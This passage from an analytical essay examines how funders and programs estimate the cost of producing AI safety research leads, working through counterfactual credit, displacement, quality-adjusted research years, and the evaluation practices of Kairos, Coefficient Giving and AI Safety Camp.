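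But the near misses could also attend other fellowships, so their 6% already includes any leads those fellowships produced without this program. The 4.8 is the number of leads that would disappear if this program closed and the others stayed open. A funder deciding whether to keep this program open shouldn't reduce it again to account for the other fellowships.

Credit shares divide the additional leads that programs create together, not an estimate of what one program added to the other's results. Suppose two programs cost $6 million each and together create eight additional leads. Giving each program half the credit assigns it four leads at $1.5 million each, which matches the joint cost per lead of $12 million divided by eight.

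If an evaluator adds an alumnus's later $150,000 grant to the program's costs and also gives the funder part of the credit for that alumnus, the grant counts against the program twice. The evaluator should either count the grant as a cost of producing the lead, without crediting the funder, or report the program's and the funder's costs separately and split the credit between them.

### Displacement and new posts

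Comparing alumni with near misses can't detect most displacement, because it tracks people rather than positions. If an alumnus takes over an existing research team that an equally good person would otherwise have led, the program has one more lead among its alumni, but the field has the same number as before.

Over five cohorts, the invented program spends $30 million and creates 24 additional leads among its applicants. Ten of them take over existing teams and 14 start new ones. If all ten displace equally good candidates who then lead nothing, the field gains only 14 leads, at about $2.1 million each. If four of the displaced candidates lead other new teams instead, the field gains 18, at about $1.7 million each.

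The alumni who took over existing teams may also have been better than the other candidates. Hiring managers could tell an evaluator how close the decision was. If the second choice would have done 80% as much good in the same post, the alumnus added the remaining 20%.

A lead who opens new posts adds to the field's limited supervision, whereas someone hired into an existing post uses some of it. So many juniors are finishing programs that a new team could probably hire without leaving other teams short of staff.

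New posts can still displace other work, because they need money. If a funder gives a new lead $1 million that would otherwise have paid for another good team, the field has swapped one team for another. If the money would have gone unspent because nobody else could use it, the new posts are a gain. Evaluators can ask the funder which was the case. They can also find out how long research vacancies stay open and why employers' searches fail, which would show whether the field is short of applicants, money or supervisors.

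An evaluator who credits a program with the research of a lead's five employees also has to count their salaries. At $200,000 a year each, these would total $3 million over three years, far more than the program spent on the lead. It is usually simpler to price the lead alone and report the new jobs separately.

### AI Safety Camp's price for a new researcher

Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp appeared in January 2024. While appealing for donations, the camp's organisers announced the preliminary result that it creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

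The camp clearly stood to gain from a low cost estimate. It had chosen and paid the assessor, and the organisers warned in the same appeal that they were running out of personal savings and that the camp would probably end without new money. The estimate may still be right, but it is a preliminary figure in a donation appeal and should be checked.

The range is at least arithmetically plausible. At those prices, the tenth edition's $189,000 would pay for 6 to 16 new researchers, or about 4% to 10% of participants in a camp the size of the ninth edition.

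It is much harder to establish whether the camp *created* these researchers, as Arb cautioned. If half of the people counted in the estimate would have become researchers anyway, the cost per researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000.

The estimate is also per dollar of funding, so it leaves out unpaid work. For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp planned up to 40 projects and offered stipends of $1,500 to research leads and $1,000 to team members, but only to those who said the money would help their work. Even at the minimum of ten hours a week for three months, a research lead who accepted the stipend would earn less than $12 an hour. Forty research leads working the minimum would put in about 5,200 hours. At $50 an hour, their time would be worth $260,000, more than the $230,000 the camp wanted for all stipends.

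Recent budgets are still small. For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp sought up to $126,000 for basic costs and up to $180,000 if it was to plan further ahead and hire another organiser.

Neither the old price nor the newer budgets show the camp's cost per lead. A new researcher may spend years carrying out other people's plans. If one in ten of the researchers in Arb's estimate became a lead because of the camp, each lead would have cost $120,000 to $300,000 in funding. At one in 50, the cost would be $600,000 to $1.5 million.

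### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned more ambitious models, which convert a program's effect on whole careers into quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the ability of AI systems to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

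The model converts any other work into this unit with a set of weights:

QARYs per participant = *e* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *s*(*t*) d*t*

- *e* is the type of researcher. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
- *a* is research ability compared with the average in machine learning.
- *h* is the amount of research the person does in year *t*.
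- *r* is the relevance of the topic. Work that the center considers to have little to do with safety counts as 0.
- *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak.
- *d* is a discount for later work. Each year of delay makes research 20% less valuable, so a year of work eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year today.
- *s* is the probability that the person is still working in AI.

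The integral adds up the product over 60 years. The program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it.

In the simplest worked example, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The program leads them to work on adversarial robustness from year two to year 60 instead of on irrelevant topics. With no discounting, each produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program creates 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

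The models covered four real or typical student programs. Atlas was a ten-day program for high school students that came with a scholarship, and MLSS was the center's own summer course for undergraduates. The other two were a well-funded safety group at a top university and stipends for undergraduate research. The table shows how many QARYs each created as the modellers added more of the weights:

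| Program | Cost | Numbers and career prospects | With ability and relevance | With productivity, staying in AI and discounting | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 350 | 3,100 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 90 | 340 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 170 | 980 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 130 | 900 | 17 | 340 |

The undergraduate stipends came out about 70 times as cost-effective as Atlas. Atlas did badly mainly because it spent so much on each participant, but also because high school students take a long time to begin research. The student group lost less to discounting because some of its members were already doing PhDs. The group ranks first of the four if the discount is very high and joint last if it is very low.

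For comparison, the modellers put the cost of funding one very productive scientist for a year at $500,000 and the benefit at 84 QARYs, or about 170 per $1 million. A commenter wondered how one year of work could be worth 84. The modellers assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and moves to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs, or 84 after adjustments for delay and productivity. If the scientist had only three times the average ability, the result would be about 50 QARYs per $1 million, well below the student group instead of slightly above it. Another commenter looked through the published code and couldn't find where the tenfold ability came from.

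Most of the inputs are opinions. The modellers describe them as first-pass guesses, which people often gave after "a short moment of thought" and the modellers then adjusted. The Atlas organisers were too busy to help when asked, so the modellers leaned towards optimism about outside programs. One reader asked them to separate the center's own views from evidence the programs had collected, which would make the results much easier to judge.

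Relevance affects the results most. The modellers say that switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a program's impact a thousandfold. But when they roughly tripled fixed costs other than labour, or cut them to a third, every program's cost-effectiveness changed by less than a factor of three. The cost per lead of the invented program above also depends far more on what the program achieved than on what it spent.

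These models are mainly of historical interest, because MLSS had already closed when the results came out and Atlas was about to cut its stipends. The method is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions, and anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and rerun the published code.

QARYs don't include a separate value for leads either. The closest is the weight of 10 for professors, many of whom run research groups, but that weight depends on job title rather than on who chooses the research questions. With these weights, a 5% chance of becoming a professor is worth as much as a 50% chance of becoming a research scientist. A team lead at an AI company would presumably count as a scientist, with a weight of 1. The modellers also warn that they may have missed diffuse effects and interactions between programs, which could include much of what a lead does for other people's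 research.

With a weight of 10 and the survey's $125,000 per researcher, a lead would be worth $1.25 million, which is also the invented program's middle price per lead. A funder who used a weight of 5 would conclude that the program cost twice what it was worth. There is little evidence for either weight.

### One exceptional lead

All the prices so far count leads as equally valuable. The MATS commenter on the grantmaking survey guessed that researchers they would describe in the same words could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. That is one person's impression, but the Center for AI Safety's modellers also thought it might be reasonable to rate people's abilities several orders of magnitude apart after seeing their publications. They added that nobody could be nearly so confident before seeing the publications.

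Suppose each additional lead has a 2% chance of doing work worth 100 units and otherwise does work worth one unit. The average is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 = 2.98 units per lead, and about two thirds of it comes from the exceptional 2%. A $6 million cohort that produces five additional leads therefore yields about 15 units on average, and each unit costs about $400,000.

Hardly any cohort would be close to that average. About 90% of cohorts would have no exceptional lead and would appear to cost $1.2 million per unit. The other 10% would have at least one and would appear to cost less than $60,000 per unit. Two equally good programs could therefore differ twentyfold in apparent cost by luck, and a funder who judged each program by one cohort would probably close the wrong ones. An evaluator would need about 150 additional leads, or 30 cohorts, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exceptional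 lead.

Programs can use this argument to defend almost any result, since a cohort will usually have no notable successes whether the program is excellent or useless. A program that relies on the argument should say in advance what would count as an exceptional success and how often it expects one. If it expects one in every ten cohorts and that estimate is right, the chance of having none after 40 cohorts is less than 2%.

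When a program has a famous success, evaluators should give the results with and without that person, and look much harder at what the program did for that person than for anyone else. If the program raised an exceptional lead's chance of doing the work by 50 percentage points, it added 50 units, but if by only five points, it added five, about as much as the rest of the cohort put together. For MATS, the obvious case is Apollo Research. A funder who thinks Apollo is worth far more than a typical research group would learn more from checking Hobbhahn's account of how it began than from coding another 20 alumni.

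## How funders and programs have decided what worked

Programs have expanded and closed without anyone publishing an estimate of how many additional leads they create. But the people who made those decisions often gave reasons, so we can see what evidence they used and whether they judged the programs by research leadership. Most used other criteria, but Refine's founder did judge it that way, and gave up the incubator after it missed its own target for new research agendas.

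### Kairos's $50 million

Kairos, which runs SPAR, announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to it for two years. An earlier grant from the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, was $886,285. The funder explained that grant in one sentence about improving the supply of talent and named no target.

In its announcement, Kairos says that "a recent shallow retrospective" identified "around 80 people who got into full-time roles in core AI safety organizations" after its programs. It writes that it was "the primary mediator of their journey into AI safety" for "a very large fraction" of them. Kairos explains in a footnote that an AI agent searched for everyone in its program records, and staff then checked each person the agent found. They counted only roles at organisations that Kairos considers committed to the mission, and Kairos calls the total conservative.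 In the same footnote, Kairos says it is harder to be sure what would have happened without its programs, and it writes "a large fraction" instead of "a very large fraction".

Starting from program records avoids the problem of missing survey answers, but Kairos doesn't report how many people it searched for. Eighty people would be 20% of 400 participants but only 4% of 2,000. A full-time role also doesn't have to involve research, let alone leading it.

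Thomas-Walters wrote that Kairos had raised the $50 million on this retrospective. Kairos claimed less in its announcement, where it presents the 80 people as evidence that its earlier strategy worked, and Coefficient Giving may have had much better information. Respondents to the grantmaking survey valued one more technical researcher at $125,000. At that value, $50 million would have to add roughly 400 researchers to be worth spending, which is five times the number Kairos found, even if it deserves full credit for all of them. SPAR has quintupled in size, so 400 is possible, but a funder would be paying more for expected growth than for past results.

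Much of the money isn't meant for researchers. Until January 2026 Kairos had three staff and concentrated on programs that could take extra participants cheaply. It changed strategy in February, citing new views about what the field needed, more confidence in its own abilities and more available funding. In April it argued that the field's biggest shortage was now of people who can run projects and organisations, whom it calls generalists, rather than of researchers. It has since launched a residency for generalists and taken over a series of workshops, and it plans to open an incubator in early 2027. If Kairos succeeds, the field may gain many useful people but few research leads, so counting leads would be the wrong test for most of this grant.

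Kairos also now believes that its most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact, rather than the one to three years it used to assume. It attributes the change to many people feeling more urgency, and says some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. As evidence, it describes "a large number of people converting unusually fast" among roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% in its program for university organisers.

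Growth alone could produce that pattern. Suppose three of the top ten people in a cohort of 100 start work within nine months. In a cohort of 500 with the same success rate, 15 of the top 50 would do so. The number of fast starters would rise fivefold without anyone starting sooner. Censoring could also make recent participants look faster, because the slower ones haven't started yet. Kairos may have allowed for both problems, but to check, readers would need the share of each cohort that had started work after the same length of time. Five to nine months is also only the time it takes to begin contributing, and leading research could come much later.

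One reader of the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions and overestimating how clear the success criteria would be in each. Kairos calls all its new projects bets and says it will change them when its assumptions fail. To do that well, it has to decide beforehand which results would count as failure.

### What Coefficient Giving has published

Coefficient Giving has not published the investigations of MATS that Kidd mentioned. The public can see how much the funder paid for the program, but not whether the funder counted leads or what result would have made it stop funding MATS.

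Another team at the funder has been more open. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026) reviews its first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It covers many causes, most heavily global health and development, so we can't infer from it how a different team judged Kairos or MATS. The team received 474 applications and awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organisations, though it had originally expected to spend about $5 million.

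The most common grants went to career advice and fellowship programs linked to effective altruism. The team judged these by how many high-impact career transitions they could produce relative to their cost. Most programs don't both define a clear outcome and compare it with cost. But this measure counts someone who moves into a junior post the same as someone who starts a research group.

Coefficient Giving also estimates that each dollar it granted will create about $5,500 of social benefit, but warns that the figure is early and uncertain. At that rate, the full $13 million in grants would produce about $72 billion of benefit. An estimate that large must depend heavily on the value the modellers assumed for a career change, so it is a poor substitute for following the people who changed careers.

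The team reported "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes" and is considering an internal project to set clearer standards. One of its grants already pays for the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries, to study its long-term effects on careers and institutions. A funder could pay for a similar study of an AI safety fellowship.

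In the retrospective, the team also reports that it had forecast a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it received almost 12 times that many. Because it had written the forecast down, it could tell how badly it had underestimated the field. It could also record forecasts of its grants' results and check them later.

### AI Safety Camp before and after its assessment

AI Safety Camp's funding before and after Arb's outside assessment offers a way to check whether such evidence brings in money.

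AI Safety Camp's funding problems began before the assessment. Some of its grants had come from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, and it froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money. In June 2023 it also froze a year's salary for three staff. One left, and the other two ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends.

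Ellen said AI Safety Camp hadn't applied to Open Philanthropy's regular grant programs because it didn't fit them. Open Philanthropy had also turned down a short application to replace the FTX money, and Ellen thought his public criticism of its support for AI companies hadn't helped. The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons for turning the camp down had much more to do with research leadership. The fund's evaluator, Oliver Habryka, wrote in a comment on the camp's January 2024 appeal for donations that he had mostly judged the proposed research leads and their teams. Almost none of them excited him, and he thought the leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

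Habryka still thought the fund's grants to earlier camps had been good. He believed Arb's assessment relied on that record, and he didn't want to do the same because the new camp depended more on its research leads. This is a fair objection to judging a program by its past alumni, but his alternative was one person's opinion of people and plans. Experienced safety researchers agree so little about research proposals that another evaluator might well have chosen different teams.

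The camp went ahead anyway, so an evaluator could now test Habryka's judgement. They could ask him for his original ratings and check whether the leads he liked are more likely than those he turned down to pass the test for an independent lead today. If not, funders should be slower to reject a camp on such grounds.

AI Safety Camp used Arb's preliminary estimate of the cost per new researcher in its January appeal, but there is little sign that the assessment changed anyone's mind. By then one private donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000 between them, but the camp needed another $21,000 to keep those offers. The €5,000 donor, a former participant then at Apollo Research, explained that his own camp had been fantastic and had probably made him a safety researcher. By April the camp had raised just enough to pay two organisers for one more edition, according to its post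 *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Ellen later reported finding money for back pay and salaries, but he was soon appealing for private donations again because grants were scarce.

For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp argued to funders that it brings new people into the field cheaply and would cost more to restart than to keep running. It also said that it works as an incubator for unusual ideas, and that projects begun at the camp had since received $1.4 million in grants.

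The grants are better evidence of leadership than a list of jobs because they show that somebody was willing to back the project. The camp lists grants for 11 of the roughly 100 projects in its first nine editions. At the $7,000 a month the camp budgeted for its organisers' salaries, six months of work costs $42,000, and only five of the 11 projects raised at least that much. Those five might meet the resources condition for an independent lead, but the camp would still have to show who chose the research question and whether that person was already a lead on admission. About half of the $1.4 million in grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported the camp, so part of this evidence is one funder's opinion counted twice.

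That fund decides in an unusual way. Each evaluator estimates how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the funder, Jaan Tallinn, decides how far to defer to each evaluator. An algorithm then works out the amounts. The 2025 round had a main panel of six people and two specialised panels of three, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives these results for four organisations that run programs:

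| Organisation | Main panel | Freedom panel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Catalyze Impact, an incubator | $0 | $74,000 | $74,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $289,000 |

The main panel recommended nothing for the camp, and the freedom panel recommended nothing for MATS. A panel may have recommended nothing for a program it thought useful because it preferred to spend its money elsewhere. But the camp's alumni were the same for every panel, and its $200,000 depended on three people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't publish reasons for individual amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the panels considered research leadership.

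The camp's $200,000 included a $110,000 pledge to match other people's donations. Thomas-Walters said the camp had never held a grant from a major funder, which is right only if this fund doesn't count as major.

In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 and set a goal of $90,000. The appeal includes praise from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and one of the three people on the freedom panel, who begins "By all accounts" and adds that everyone says the camp is great. His support may be well founded, but as he words it, it rests on reputation. AI Safety Camp also promised to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously before accepting them, which is closer to what Habryka wanted than a count of alumni.

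### Who should do the evaluating

Kidd, now chief executive of MATS, defended Coefficient Giving's private investigations by arguing that the funder employs most of the field's best evaluators. He thought it was probably much better at evaluating programs than an outside consultant, because he believes the work takes detailed technical knowledge. Programs ultimately aim to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that reduction directly in the near term, and he warned that the available substitute measures could be very misleading.

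One critic replied that people who receive AI safety grants often claim that their field is too unusual for the normal rules. In other fields, the critic said, almost everyone prefers an independent analysis to an in-house one. The critic also argued that choosing grants differs from measuring their effects, and gave the example of GiveWell, which recommends charities. GiveWell assesses whether to fund the distribution of a diarrhoea treatment, but relies on specialists to measure how well the distribution works. Another critic doubted that many AI safety experts have any training in impact analysis.

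Publication matters even if the private work is excellent, because other programs can't learn from an investigation they haven't read and other donors can't find its mistakes. It would also help applicants decide which fellowship is worth three months of their time. One commenter suggested that a funder might have to keep its reasoning private because disclosing it could corrupt its decisions, for example if applicants tailored their proposals to the criteria. This is a reason to withhold notes on individual people and perhaps some of the scoring, but not response rates or the results of a comparison with near misses.

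The disagreement is smaller than it first appeared. Kidd later wrote that an analysis by a capable independent team was "obviously to be preferred", and that a GiveWell for AI safety would be great. He worried that such a team would need people who understand AI safety strategy, whom grantmakers in the field already struggle to hire. He would fund such a team himself if he didn't have a conflict of interest. Besides running MATS, he recommends grants through Manifund, sits on the boards of two other organisations in the field and advises programs including the Pivotal fellowship. These ties make it hard for him to choose an evaluator for his own program, and many experienced people in this small field have similar ones.

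A small team of ordinary evaluators could do most of the counting, though. Checking whether 500 accepted and 500 rejected applicants have jobs, grants or research teams requires care but not scarce expertise. Kidd's argument applies mainly to the later question of whether the research is worth doing, which the team could put to a panel of specialists for a few days each.

Coefficient Giving has another reason to have outsiders evaluate Kairos. Kairos thanks the funder's staff, particularly Asya Bergal, for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Close advice may well improve a program, but if the same staff later decide whether the strategy worked, they will be judging their own advice.

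Paying an outside evaluator doesn't guarantee independence either. A commenter on the camp's appeal argued that people rarely say anything strongly negative in public about whoever is paying them. An organiser replied that the camp was unlikely to hire Arb again, but the commenter thought an evaluator would still feel indebted and have other clients to think about. Ellen agreed that evaluators rarely dare to criticise a client.

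As a precaution, AI Safety Camp's organisers asked Arb for neutral research. Arb gave the main role to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, although another member of Arb's team had taken part in early editions. The organisers also asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much it had mattered to them. This was sensible because the camp's value may come from a few people, but it steered part of the study towards those most likely to praise the camp. Ellen told readers to be somewhat sceptical of the report.

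### Why successful programs have little reason to ask

Kidd attributed the camp's assessment to its trouble raising money, but the organisers gave other reasons. They had lacked the staff to do a proper follow-up themselves, they wanted to test their own beliefs, and they had to decide whether to bring back the in-person camp. Kidd's point about incentives still holds, as a hypothetical example shows.

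Suppose a popular program has a 90% chance of renewal. A favourable study would raise this to 95%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 40%. If the organisers think there is a 70% chance of a favourable result, publishing a study lowers their overall chance of renewal:

(0.70 × 95%) + (0.30 × 40%) = 78.5%

By contrast, a study would help a struggling program that has a 20% chance of renewal. If a favourable result would raise that chance to 60% and an unfavourable one would lower it to 5%, the study more than doubles the program's overall chance, to 43.5%. Only the struggling program improves its chance of renewal by seeking a study, even if both programs are equally honest and equally good.

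A funder can change this incentive. If it renewed only half of the programs that had no study, the popular program would have a 50% chance of renewal without a study and a 78.5% chance with one. Commissioning a study would then be in its organisers' interest, which it currently isn't.

Mentors also limit what a program can study, because MATS treats them as its main client and is reluctant to annoy them with a randomised trial. Kidd raised two ideas that wouldn't interfere with mentors' choices, a panel of experts to assess fellows' final research and a database that tracks everyone who works in AI safety. He also reported that MATS uses fellows' outcomes and feedback to choose mentors for later rounds, so it could publish how often those outcomes led it to drop a mentor.

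One commenter, who preferred improving programs to measuring their effects, suggested that programs choose a short-term performance target and hire a talented manager whose rewards depend on meeting it. This could quickly improve applications, teaching or job placement, but it would be a bad way to produce research leads. A manager whose pay depends on this year's results has a strong reason to prefer fellows who can take a job soon over those who need two years to develop an idea.

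### What a funder could require

The cheapest time to arrange an evaluation is before the money arrives, while the funder has the most influence and nobody knows the results. A grant agreement could include these conditions:

- *A named outcome.* The program states what the money is for and how it will recognise success. Kairos, for example, could report research leads and generalists separately, so that success with one group doesn't hide failure with the other.
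- *A forecast.* Before the first cohort, the funder and the program each write down how many additional leads they expect. They publish both numbers with the results.
- *A follow-up date and the money to reach it.* Kairos's grant lasts two years, so it will end before anybody who joins under it has been out of the admissions process for three. The funder should set aside the cost of the three-year count at the start, in case it doesn't renew the program.
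- *Records of rejected applicants.* The program keeps their scores, first-round decisions and contact details, with their consent to a later study.
- *An evaluator whom the program doesn't choose.* The funder pays, and someone with no stake in either organisation selects the team. The program can correct factual errors but can't stop publication.
- *A decision rule.* The funder says in advance which results would lead it to expand the program, continue it or stop.

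The records would be especially valuable at SPAR, which received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Paying 500 near misses $50 each to answer a survey would cost $25,000, or 0.05% of Kairos's grant. One round would still be too small to show whether admission produces more leads. If admission to a part-time program for beginners raised the share who become leads from 1% to 2%, an evaluator would need about 2,300 admitted applicants and 2,300 near misses to detect the difference. That would take nearly five rounds. SPAR could reach that number by itself, but only if it starts keeping the records now.

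A fixed outcome could burden an organisation that changes its plans as often as Kairos does. The agreement can allow changes if the program records the date of each one and still reports the original measure for people it has already admitted. The funder will want to know if the strategy changed because the first one was failing.

A large funder should be able to afford a proper follow-up. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* already lists better ways of evaluating impact in giving and careers among the things its careers team funds. A small program may not have the money. The camp's eleventh edition could support 25 projects if it raised $40,000, and a proper follow-up might cost as much as the camp. Funders should ask a program of that size only to keep and share its records, and should pay for the analysis themselves as part of a study of several programs.
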